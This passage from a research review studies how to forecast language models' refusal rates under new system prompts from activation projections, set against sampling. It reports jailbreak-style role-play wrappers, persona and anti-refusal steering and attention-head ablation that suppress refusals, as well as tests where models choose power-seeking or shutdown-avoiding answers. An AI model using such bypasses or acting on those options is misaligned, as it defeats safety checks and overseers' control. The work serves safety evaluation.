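To predict which prompts would do this, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token before the response and averaged its cosine similarity to the average activation from training. They did this for 18 system prompts, and used different questions for the activations and for the behavior. In a second experiment, with 20 prompts, the behavior was writing in capital letters. They compared the results with the similarity between the texts of the prompts, which they measured with a separate embedding model:

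| Behavior and model | Spearman, activations | Spearman, text |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably did so badly on capital letters because a prompt that forbids them looks a lot like one that requires them, while a prompt to write like a royal herald doesn't mention them. Safety instructions pose the same problem, since strict and permissive prompts can use nearly the same words. The capital-letters result is the best evidence so far that activations can reveal something about a new system prompt that a simple comparison of texts misses.

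This result still falls short of a refusal forecast. The researchers predicted the order of the prompts and did not fit a curve to predict rates. Each figure is an average over several fine-tuned versions of a model, but a single rank correlation of 0.77 from 18 prompts would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The researchers also chose the layer with the highest correlation. They describe the prompts used for that choice as held out, but list only one set for each behavior, so it's unclear how independent the choice was. The task may also be easier than predicting refusals, because fine-tuning had tied the behavior to one known prompt, which gave them an obvious prompt to compare the others with.

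### Why the size of a change is not enough

A simpler measure would be how much a system prompt changes the activations overall. Usama and Chang (2026) measured this for 20 system prompts in 17 models in *The System Prompt Illusion*. They calculated the share of layers where activations with and without the system prompt had a centered kernel alignment (CKA, a similarity measure) below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts changed 50.3% of layers on average, while safety prompts changed only 7.3%. Across all 17 models, this share had a rank correlation of 0.761 with how much system prompts changed the text of responses. That result compares models, so it doesn't show which prompt will have the larger effect within one model.

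Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety prompts but don't act on them deeply. Their measure, CKA, can't support that conclusion because it starts by subtracting the average activation over all tokens. If a safety prompt added the same vector to every token, CKA would not change, even if the vector pointed along the refusal direction and caused many more refusals. They also found that a prompt removing all restrictions produced almost the same pattern of change across layers as prompts imposing them (a correlation of 0.997). Forecasting refusals requires knowing which way the activations moved, which a projection onto the refusal direction measures.

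### When the format of the prompt changes

A projection can also respond to a prompt's format instead of its meaning. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model is being evaluated or in real use. At every layer tested, standard probes classified more than 94% of a set of real-use prompts as evaluations because the prompts were formatted like a benchmark. Probes trained on data in which format and purpose varied independently learned to distinguish the two. A refusal curve could have the same problem if all the strict prompts in its calibration set were long bulleted lists and all the permissive ones were single sentences.

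Long inputs are difficult to handle even with a large engineering effort. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs failed to generalize to long ones. New probe designs helped with length, but reliable performance across different kinds of input also required more varied training data. Many of the studies of system prompts used instructions of only a sentence or a short paragraph, whereas the chat assistants' prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected were typically much longer. A forecast for such assistants would need calibration prompts about as long as theirs.

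## Does projection beat sampling the model's responses?

A developer who wants to know the refusal rate under a new system prompt can sample a few hundred responses and count the refusals. A projection is useful only if it gets about as close to the true rate with less compute. No published study appears to have predicted refusal rates under unseen system prompts, so we can't yet say which method is better, but we can calculate how accurate a projection would have to be to match sampling. For a single prompt and a common kind of refusal, sampling is hard to beat. Projections look more promising for screening thousands of prompts and for directing sampling toward rare failures.

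### A fair contest

The evaluator should test both methods on the same new system prompts and requests, then compare each result with the refusal rate in a much larger sample of responses. If the true refusal rate is 10%, the rate in a reference sample of 10,000 independent responses will typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of it. The same judge model should label all the responses, including those used to calibrate the projection. Otherwise, a disagreement between judges would look like a forecasting error.

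The methods should also get equal computation. Projection saves computation by not generating or judging responses, by an amount that depends on the model and the length of its responses. Once Huang and colleagues had calibrated RAS, scoring another checkpoint took about a sixth as long as a behavioral test for Llama and less than 1% as long for Gemma.

Calibration also requires sampling. Suppose a forecaster calibrates on 50 system prompts, with 300 requests per prompt and four responses to each request. That takes 60,000 responses, enough to test 200 new prompts with 300 responses each. Projection therefore reduces the total number of responses sampled only if there are more than 200 new prompts to assess, and a new version of the model may need a new calibration.

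### How accurate a sample is

Count each response as 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. If the chance of refusal is p, the variance of one such count is p(1 − p). The average of n independent counts therefore has a standard error, or typical error, of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 10%, 100 responses give a standard error of 3 percentage points and 900 responses give 1 point.

Sampling the same request again adds less than sampling a new one, because a model that refused a request once will probably refuse it the next time. Let k be the number of responses per request, n the total number of responses and ρ the correlation between responses to the same request. The standard error is then

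√(p(1 − p) / n × [1 + (k − 1)ρ])

Ten responses to each of 100 requests, 1,000 in total, are only as informative as 122 independent responses when ρ = 0.8.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* provides some evidence that models are this consistent. It tested 300 requests in three wordings each, and depending on the model, 75% to 94% of the requests got the same kind of response in all three. Three responses can only give refusal rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the study's finding that almost no request had a rate between 40% and 60% means little.

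For some requests, the chance of a harmful response depends heavily on the wording. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), used another model to write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully about once in 8 million tries. For the paraphrase most likely to get a harmful response, the estimate was 28%. Sampling thousands of responses to the original question would not have revealed the paraphrase's risk.

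The formula above describes how well a sample represents all requests of a certain kind. If the developer cares only about a fixed set of requests, sampling is more accurate when the model responds consistently to each one. For example, if a model always refuses 30 of 300 requests and never refuses the other 270, sampling one response to each gives its exact refusal rate of 10%. A projection would have to be almost perfect to match that accuracy.

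### How many responses a forecast is worth

Let e be the projection's typical error on new system prompts (the root-mean-square error). To find the sample size that gives the same error, set the two equal:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = e, so n = p(1 − p) / e²

At p = 10%, a forecast with a typical error of 3 points is as accurate as sampling 100 independent responses, and one with an error of 1 point is as accurate as sampling 900. With more responses than that, sampling is more accurate, because its error keeps shrinking as n grows, while part of the projection's error is systematic. Rerunning the forward passes gives the same answer, and adding requests doesn't correct for an effect of the system prompt that the projection misses.

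A forecast can also seem more valuable than it is. Suppose that refusal rates under new system prompts average 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Someone who always guesses 10% without looking at the prompt has a typical error of 5 points, and so the guess is worth 36 responses. A well-calibrated forecast whose correlation with the true rates is r has an error of 5 × √(1 − r²) points:

| Correlation with true rates | Typical error (points) | Worth in responses |
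|---|---|---|
| 0 (always guessing 10%) | 5.0 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 189 |
| 0.98 | 1.0 | 909 |

A forecast with a correlation of 0.5 is worth only 12 more responses than a blind guess. In the study of fine-tuned models that had learned bad behavior under a malicious system prompt, activations ranked new prompts with correlations of 0.77 to 0.92. A refusal forecast that reached 0.9 and also got the rates right would replace about 190 responses per prompt, which is trivial for a single prompt but adds up to about 1.9 million responses over 10,000 prompts.

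Projection compares better with sampling as the outcome gets rarer, provided that the forecast's error stays constant in log-odds. For requests with similar refusal rates, an error of 0.5 in log-odds is about 4.5 percentage points at p = 10%, which makes the forecast about as accurate as an estimate from 44 sampled responses. At p = 1%, the same error is about 0.5 points, and matching it takes 404 responses. At p = 0.1%, it takes about 4,000. However, the error probably won't stay constant, because the fitted curve is least certain at the extremes.

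### Rare failures

An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 will usually not appear in a sample of a few thousand responses, so the estimate will be zero. Angell and colleagues showed how much a small sample can miss when they gave five models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of requests got at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

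Those later figures may be too high. A judge that flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of the 10,000 responses to a request, even if all of them were harmless. When failures are this rare, false alarms can outnumber them.

Wu and Hilton (2024) turned the problem into a benchmark in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a small model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one, given random inputs such as hexadecimal strings or Spanish words. They established the true probabilities with about 4 billion inputs and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then tested how well each method estimated these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model.

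Wu and Hilton tried two approaches:

- **Importance sampling** draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is common, and then corrects for the change. If 20% of the new inputs produce the output, and each of those inputs was 1,000 times less likely under the original distribution, the estimate is 0.02%.
- **Activation extrapolation** uses ordinary inputs but fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers and calculates how often it would produce the rare output. In the best version, they split each final activation into two parts, assumed that the parts vary independently, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4 billion artificial ones.

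Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. Forecasting refusals from projections is more like the other, less accurate approach. However, importance sampling works only if someone can find inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if we treat the output as random.

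These experiments were much simpler than predicting the effect of a system prompt. The models had at most four layers, the behavior was a single token, and each input consisted of independently drawn tokens.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same benchmark and found that the best method depends on which mistakes matter more. They point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which nobody could do in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. They also built a new estimator that approaches the rare event in stages. For example, five stages with a 10% chance each give an overall chance of 1 in 100,000.

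When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new estimator beat Wu and Hilton's activation method in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's method won because it tends to guess too high. Someone forecasting harmful compliance must also choose how to weigh the two errors, and might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate it.

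Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that hopes to take activation-based estimation much further. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the aim as using a model's learned algorithm to work out how often the model would fail catastrophically, even if nobody has seen it do so.

### Forecasting the worst of many system prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied system prompts directly but didn't try to predict the effect of any particular one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts that made the model an assistant in areas such as sales and medicine, with various personalities. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. They then used a few hundred prompts to forecast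 the highest probability of a misaligned answer across tens of thousands of them.

The method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and relies on the highest score tending to rise by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the highest probability is typically 6.6% among 100 prompts and 19% among 1,000. The corresponding scores are −1 and −0.5, so each tenfold increase adds 0.5. The method then forecasts a top score of 0 for 10,000 prompts, which is a probability of 37%, and 0.5 for 100,000 prompts, which is 55%. The developer would learn that at least one of 100,000 prompts will probably push the model past 50%, even though no tested prompt came close.

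Across all questions, these forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 12. On questions where no tested prompt had exceeded 50%, the errors were 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the simpler method. The forecasts depend on future prompts resembling the tested ones. Multiple-choice answers also may not reflect what a model does in open conversation.

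This is useful to a company that hosts many businesses' system prompts and wants to know how bad the worst one will be, but it doesn't identify which prompt that is. A projection might, since it gives a separate number for each prompt.

### Other cheap predictors

Projection also has to beat other shortcuts, most obviously the probability that the response will open with a refusal, which comes from the same forward pass. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probability of one stock opening separated refusals from answers only moderately well. But opening probabilities come from the end of the network, so they may reflect changes that projection misses, such as when a system prompt lowers the threshold for refusing without moving activations along the refusal direction.

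The opening words of a response can still be misleading. Jones and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested dangerous chemistry questions. They could calculate the probability of one specific harmful sentence in a single forward pass, but this missed every other way of giving the same instructions. A reasoning model's first token usually begins its reasoning, so it may be a poor guide to the eventual answer.

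Another option is to ask the model whether it would refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, four models first predicted whether they would refuse a request and then received it in a fresh conversation. The predictions were right 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. On requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%.

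A model can predict refusals accurately on single requests and still misestimate the refusal rate. Over 900 predictions, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted 60 refusals and missed only 3, so it would overestimate the rate by 6.3 percentage points. GPT-5.2 made more mistakes, but its 45 false predictions of refusal and 55 missed refusals nearly canceled out, so it would underestimate the rate by only 1.1 points. Calibration could remove a constant bias like Claude Sonnet 4's, but the study varied the requests and not the system prompt, so it doesn't show whether the bias stays constant across prompts.

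A separate judge model could also read the system prompt and predict its effect. It would need no access to the model under test, and the forecaster could show it the calibration prompts and their refusal rates. This would be a much stronger baseline than the text similarity measure that activations beat in the study of malicious prompts, since a language model can distinguish forbidding something from requiring it. The judge would probably do worst on prompts whose effect isn't apparent from their text, such as the sociodemographic personas that raised false refusals. Any test of projection should include this judge, because if reading the prompt works just as well, there is no reason to record activations.

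### Combining projection and sampling

The simplest way for a developer to combine the two methods is to run the projection on every new system prompt and sample responses only where the forecast is alarming or close to the limit. The projection may wrongly clear some prompts, so the developer should also sample responses under a random selection of the cleared ones. If all the prompts in a selection of 60 are fine, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the cleared prompts are bad.

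When the developer does sample, the forecast can still contribute. If it is worth n₀ responses according to the break-even formula, the natural way to combine it with n new ones is

estimate = (n₀ × forecast + n × sampled rate) / (n₀ + n)

For example, a forecast refusal rate of 10% with a typical error of 3 points is as informative as 100 sampled responses. If the model then refuses 16 of 100 new requests, the combined estimate is 13%, with a typical error of about 2.1 points, compared with about 3 for either method alone. But if the projection is badly wrong for this system prompt, including the forecast will move the estimate away from the true rate.

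Another combination avoids that bias. Run the forward passes on a large pool of requests, sample responses to a random few, and use those to correct the average forecast:

estimate = average forecast for all requests + average of (outcome − forecast) for the sampled requests

Suppose the forecast chance of refusal averages 14% over 10,000 requests. On 300 of them chosen at random, the forecasts average 13%, but the model refuses only 9%. The forecasts were 4 points too high on this sample, so the developer subtracts 4 points from 14% and estimates a refusal rate of 10%. This estimate is unbiased even if the forecasts are terrible, but good forecasts make it more precise. If well-calibrated forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with the outcomes, the developer needs only about half as many responses as plain sampling would require for the same precision.

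### Steering samples toward rare failures

For rare failures, Angell and colleagues use the refusal direction to improve the sampling. They steer the model away from refusing, which makes harmful responses common, and sample from the steered model. They then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. This is importance sampling again, applied to responses instead of inputs.

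If the two models are too different, a few responses get enormous weights and the estimate becomes erratic. The researchers therefore blend the two models' next-token probabilities, or steer only the first part of a response and let the original model finish it. They choose the settings using 10% of the requests. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful response, so it doesn't verify the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion.

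The best use of the refusal direction for estimating harmful compliance may be to steer the model for importance sampling. A prediction from a projection is wrong whenever a system prompt changes compliance through something other than the refusal direction. With importance sampling, a poorly chosen direction makes the estimate noisier but leaves it unbiased, because the weights correct for the steering. The method still requires full responses and a judge, so it saves less computation than projection.

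*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also uses activations to guide sampling, but leaves the model unchanged. The method starts many responses at once, pauses them at regular intervals, and groups the partial responses by the similarity of their activations. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations, however rare it is. If a group contains 2 of 1,000 partial responses and gets 100 continuations, each continuation counts for a fiftieth of an ordinary response, so the group's total weight stays the same.

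This estimate is also unbiased for any grouping, but a bad grouping increases the number of samples needed. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. Grouping by activations early in the story and by a toxicity score later needed about half as many samples as plain sampling in the two best versions. Using the toxicity score throughout needed 2.6 times as many as plain sampling, and random groups needed more than five times as many. The activations early in a story evidently carried information about how it would continue that the text didn't yet show. Grouping by refusal projection might also work, although Liu and colleagues grouped whole activations.

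### Who can use activations

Anyone who can send requests to a model can sample its responses or ask it to predict its own refusals. Measuring the opening probability requires next-token probabilities, which some providers offer. Computing a projection requires the model's activations, which only the developer has if the model is closed. Angell and colleagues' method also requires changing the activations.

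In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team is putting more effort into monitors that read activations. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their outputs less informative. Lindsey describes improving, evaluating and deploying these monitors as increasingly urgent. The same week, the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warned in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

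There is less reason to read activations for refusals than for hidden reasoning, because a refusal is visible in the response. That visibility also makes a forecast from the refusal projection unusually easy to check, since a developer can sample a few hundred responses and count the refusals.

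## Which system prompts would a refusal projection misjudge?

A refusal projection should work best for system prompts that only ask for more or less caution, because Zheng and colleagues saw such prompts move activations along a refusal direction. Most real system prompts also give the assistant a character, describe its tools, set the format of its answers or restrict it to certain topics. Any of these instructions could change refusals without moving the projection, or the reverse.

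### Personas

A persona may be able to block a refusal after the model has computed the signal for it. The main evidence comes from *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. The researchers wrote system messages that asked for a compliant assistant and others that asked for the opposite. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and used the difference between the two averages as a persona direction. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B along this direction at layer 20 of 32 while it responded to 313 harmful requests.

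Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. The persona direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction (cosine similarity −0.18), so most of the push was in other directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the similarity was −0.28, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. A forecaster who measured the projection at layer 12, where Arditi and colleagues found their direction for Llama 3 8B, would have seen no change, because steering at layer 20 cannot affect earlier layers.

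When the researchers also removed the activations' component along the persona direction at layer 20, Llama's refusals returned to 96.8%. This result is less informative than it looks, because layer 20 is also where they had added the direction. If p is the persona's unit vector and k is the amount added, then

(x + kp) − [(x + kp) · p]p = x − (x · p)p

The k cancels out, so the model behaves as if nobody had steered it, except that it also loses any component along p it started with. Removing the component at layer 22 is a better test, because two more layers have used it by then. That restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. Removal at layer 24 restored refusals to only 49.8%, presumably because the persona had already influenced other parts of the activation.

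Adding the refusal direction back also produced more refusals in later layers. The refusal rate was 2.6% when the researchers added it at layer 14, 42.8% at layer 22, and 65.5% at layers 22 and 24 together. This fits the idea that the persona interferes with an existing refusal signal. If so, a projection from the middle layers would predict too many refusals.

However, the study tested refusals only by steering, always under the same short system prompt telling the model to be a helpful assistant. The steering was also very strong, and 56.2% of Llama's steered responses were incoherent. A written persona may have a much smaller effect, as it did when Li and colleagues compared steering with a matched system prompt.

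There is some behavioral evidence that written personas change how often models refuse, though not always in the same direction. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language models and found that they refused much less often with either of two personas than with none. It did not establish whether any assigned role would do this or only those two. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, by contrast, some sociodemographic personas increased false refusals. Naming a White persona added 2.18 to the log-odds of refusal, almost as much as naming a Black one.

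A developer might fix this by adding a second projection, onto a persona direction, and measuring both projections in later layers as well. The calibration set would then need to include varied personas. To check a particular prompt, the developer can sample responses with and without the sentences that describe the persona.

### Role-play

Role-play could even move the projection the wrong way. In an appendix, Bosco and Srinivasan measured how activations changed when they wrapped harmful requests in role-play. In the residual stream, the shift pointed partly toward refusal, with a cosine similarity to the refusal direction of 0.74 in Mistral-7B and between 0.52 and 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the test. At a similarity of 0.74, role-play that moves an activation by 4 units raises its projection by about 3. A fitted curve would then predict more refusals, although people use this kind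 of role-play to get fewer.

A stronger role-play wrapper had similar geometry in the two models, with a similarity of 0.55 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral, but Llama gave unsafe responses to 1% of the harmful requests and Mistral to 97%. A rising projection would have predicted Llama's behavior fairly well but Mistral's very badly. One likely reason is that this direction mixes harm with refusal, so the projection also rises when text merely looks more harmful.

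Measuring the projection at the attention output, before the model adds it to the residual stream, may fix part of the problem. Bosco and Srinivasan estimated both directions there and found similarities of only −0.11 to 0.17, so role-play would hardly change the projection. This avoids predicting an increase in refusals, but predicting no change would still be wrong for Mistral.

Adding a projection for the role-play shift may not be enough either, if the forecast simply adds up the two effects. Bosco and Srinivasan tried steering Mistral toward refusal, removing the role-play component, and doing both. They ran a similar test on Falcon-Mamba with the original wrapper. The last row shows what the separate effects would give together if they added in log-odds:

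| Unsafe responses | Mistral-7B | Falcon-Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, no intervention | 97% | 81.5% |
| Steered toward refusal | 77% | 38.0% |
| Role-play component removed | 96% | 79.5% |
| Both interventions | 5% | 17.5% |
| Both, if the effects added in log-odds | 71% | 35% |

The interventions worked much better together than their separate effects would suggest, so a forecast with two projections might need an extra term for their combination, and more calibration prompts to estimate it. These experiments used wrappers in the user's message that people had designed as attacks. A system prompt for a game or a companion app could produce a much milder shift, and developers should check the shift's sign before trusting a forecast.

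### Tools

Tool descriptions are a more common problem, since tools and protocols account for most of the words in the system prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in settings that came progressively closer to tool use. These are the refusal rates for four of the models:

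| | Ordinary chat | Told to act as an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in text | Told to call the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Instructions to act as an agent had little consistent effect on refusals. Refusals fell when the model could see relevant tools, even with instructions to answer in text, and fell further with instructions to call one. The total drop ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points across all eight models. The researchers used a judge model to score the first two settings and looked for calls to the relevant tools in the others. If they counted every response without such a call as a refusal, the measured drop would understate the real one.

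The models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from benign ones when tools were present. But a model was less likely to refuse with tools than in chat at the same harm reading, as if its threshold for refusing had risen. Suppose that, in the threshold model from earlier, harmful requests have a mean projection of 3 with a spread of 1, and tools raise the threshold from 2 to 3.5. The refusal rate falls from 84% to 31% even though the projections stay the same. A curve fitted to chat prompts would still predict 84%.

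Rodríguez and colleagues used a harm direction for their comparison, so a refusal projection might capture more of the change than this example suggests. In the tool experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the refusal projection usually fell, but restoring it prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in most of the models, so a large part of the effect probably has another cause. The simplest fix is to include tool descriptions in the calibration prompts and fit a separate intercept for them.

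### Answer formats

A rule about the format of an answer can suppress refusals even if it doesn't mention safety. Epifantsev and colleagues tested which part of a multiple-choice prompt has this effect, using hazardous questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open-ended form. The token that usually opens a refusal still had a probability of 0.34 to 0.52 when they only told the model that the question was multiple-choice, but this fell to about 0.05 when they added a rule to reply with a single letter. Three wordings of the rule gave similar results, and Qwen3-8B behaved the same way.

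The projection might detect this effect in Llama. Epifantsev and colleagues measured a drop in similarity to the refusal direction that was already present at layer 11, before the answer letter was determined in layers 15 to 18. In Qwen3-8B, the similarities were close to zero for both open and multiple-choice questions, so a projection would have shown little change even though the rule suppressed refusals.

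Even for Llama, we don't know how far the format rule alone moves the projection. Epifantsev and colleagues compared similarities only between complete multiple-choice prompts and open-ended ones, and the two sets also differed in their answer options and system prompts. They also didn't test the format rules that businesses are more likely to use, such as returning only a category label or filling in a form. Those rules also leave little room for an apology, so they could have a similar effect, but a single-letter answer is an extreme case.

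A developer can check a prompt by running the same requests with and without its format rule. The judge has to classify short answers correctly, because a search for stock refusal phrases would count every one-letter response as compliance. If the rule changes refusals but not the projection, the calibration set needs prompts with similar rules. The developer should also test the model on open-ended questions before concluding anything about its safety in ordinary conversation.

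### Rules for one topic

Many businesses want their assistant to avoid one topic and answer everything else. Suppose an online pharmacy's system prompt says never to discuss doses. The forecaster has 200 harmless requests, 10 of them about doses, and a steep curve on which the log-odds of refusal are −5 + 10s. Without the system prompt, every request has s = 0, the average for harmless requests. The rule raises s to 1 for the 10 requests about doses, while the prompt's friendly tone lowers it slightly for the rest:

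| | Requests | Change in s | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 10 | +1 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Other topics | 190 | −0.05 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| All | 200 | +0.0025 | 0.7% | 5.4% |

The average shift is almost zero, so a forecast based on it would predict no change. Converting each request's projection to a refusal probability before averaging gives the correct overall rate of 5.4%. But the pharmacy couldn't tell from that rate that its assistant now refuses nearly every question about doses.

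The request set might not include the topic that the system prompt affects. If one request in 1,000 concerns doses, a random set of 200 has an 18% chance of containing one. Behavioral sampling with the same requests would miss the change too, so this error comes from the choice of requests, not the projection.

The example assumes that a refusal caused by a business rule raises the projection as much as one caused by danger, which may not be true if refusal has several directions. There is little direct evidence on business rules. Gupta and Tanwisuth's clearer prompts stated concrete conditions, but they set general priorities, and the study's averages don't show what happens when a rule covers a single topic.

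Building part of the request set from the system prompt fixes this. A person or a language model can list the prompt's conditional rules and, for each rule, write perhaps 20 requests that trigger it and 20 that don't. For the pharmacy, these would include questions about doses and questions about the same medicines that the assistant should still answer. If the rule makes an exception for doctors, some requests should come from people who say they are doctors. The forecast should then give a separate refusal rate for each topic.

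### Clarifying questions and limited help

Some system prompts tell the model to ask what the user means, or to offer a safe part of the answer instead of refusing. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted responses into six policies:

- **Compliance:** the model does what the user asked.
- **Refusal:** it declines.
- **Clarification:** it asks a question before going further.
- **Safe help:** it offers limited help or a harmless alternative.
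- **Hierarchy preservation:** it follows a higher-priority instruction over a conflicting lower one.
- **Source isolation:** it treats instructions inside quoted or retrieved text as material to read and not as orders.

They then compared how often models used each policy under system prompts written to encourage it and under all the others:

| Response policy | Other prompts | Prompts that encourage it |
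|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Refusal | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| Clarification | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Safe help | 2.77% | 6.75% |
| Hierarchy preservation | 1.32% | 9.12% |
| Source isolation | 0.23% | 0.96% |

The prompts clearly affected every policy but never fully determined it. Clarification rose by 15 percentage points, about three times as much as refusal did under prompts that asked for refusal. For most of the models, about three quarters of the requests were tests of conflicting instructions, so these shares are not typical of harmful requests. The judge was also given only the response, so it couldn't determine whether a clarifying question was necessary or whether the model had followed the right instruction.

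A refusal rate puts five of these policies into one category. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 40. Under a new system prompt, it refuses 30, asks a clarifying question about 50 and answers 20. Refusals have halved, but so has immediate harmful compliance, so even a perfect forecast of the refusal rate would make the new prompt look more dangerous than it is. The refusal projection can also miss changes in quality. Clinicians' guidance improved responses to suicidal disclosures mostly through changes other than a shift in the projection.

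It is also unclear where clarification and safe help lie along the refusal direction. When a model asks a clarifying question, its projection may fall between those for refusals and answers, or its activations may differ from both in another direction. Kwon and colleagues' ALTSTEER study gives some reason to expect another direction. It used system prompts to get plain refusals and explained refusals of the same harmful requests, and computed a separate vector from the difference. Steering with this vector improved Llama-3.1's responses to harmful requests, whichever of three prompt wordings was used to compute it. The study used the vector to change responses, but projecting onto such a vector might also help predict them.

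A developer should at least forecast harmful compliance separately from refusal, using labels for full responses. Forecasting every policy requires a separate curve for each, and some policies are rare. For example, at the rates in the table, 300 responses would contain about 8 cases of safe help under an ordinary prompt and 20 under one that instructs the model to provide it. The labels for safe help are also among the least reliable.

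### Reasoning models

A reasoning model's decision can change while it writes out its reasoning, after the forecaster has measured the projection. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four open-weight models 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote up to five separate chains of reasoning, then five answers from each. Answers that followed the same reasoning agreed with each other much more than answers to the same request in general. In GPT-OSS-20B, fixing the reasoning left almost no variation in whether the model complied.

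The reasoning mattered more for some requests than for others. Some requests got a refusal every time, especially from Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked more closely at 32 requests for which the reasoning was decisive. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. For one request, the model refused in all 15 continuations of one opening and complied in almost all 15 continuations of another with almost the same meaning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually.

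A forecast can account for this randomness. If the model refuses a request half the time, depending on how its reasoning begins, the right prediction is 50%. The forecast can go wrong when a system prompt changes the reasoning without changing the projection measured beforehand. A prompt that tells the model to compare each request with a policy before answering might do this. *Beyond a Single Direction* makes this plausible. The researchers took compliant reasoning that a model had written under steering and gave it back to the model with the steering turned off. The text alone still affected refusals, so the reasoning and the activations both carried information about whether to refuse.

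The refusal signal can also drop just before the answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to predict refusals and applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal score rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and fell sharply at the last few tokens of the reasoning, including the template markers that close it. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. In the affected models, a projection measured before the drop would predict too many refusals.

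The high scores may partly reflect recognition of harm rather than an intention to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained the classifier on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it could have learned to detect either harm or refusal. But when they disabled about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the refusal score, fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded. So something late in the reasoning does suppress refusals in these models.

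Measuring the projection after the reasoning would detect such a drop, but it loses much of the advantage over sampling. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer, stopping after the reasoning avoids only the judge call and 23% of the generated tokens. It takes less compute to measure at the end of the prompt for every request, and also at the end of the reasoning for a small random sample. If the gap between the two measurements differs between system prompts, the forecaster shouldn't rely on the early one.

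### Long conversations

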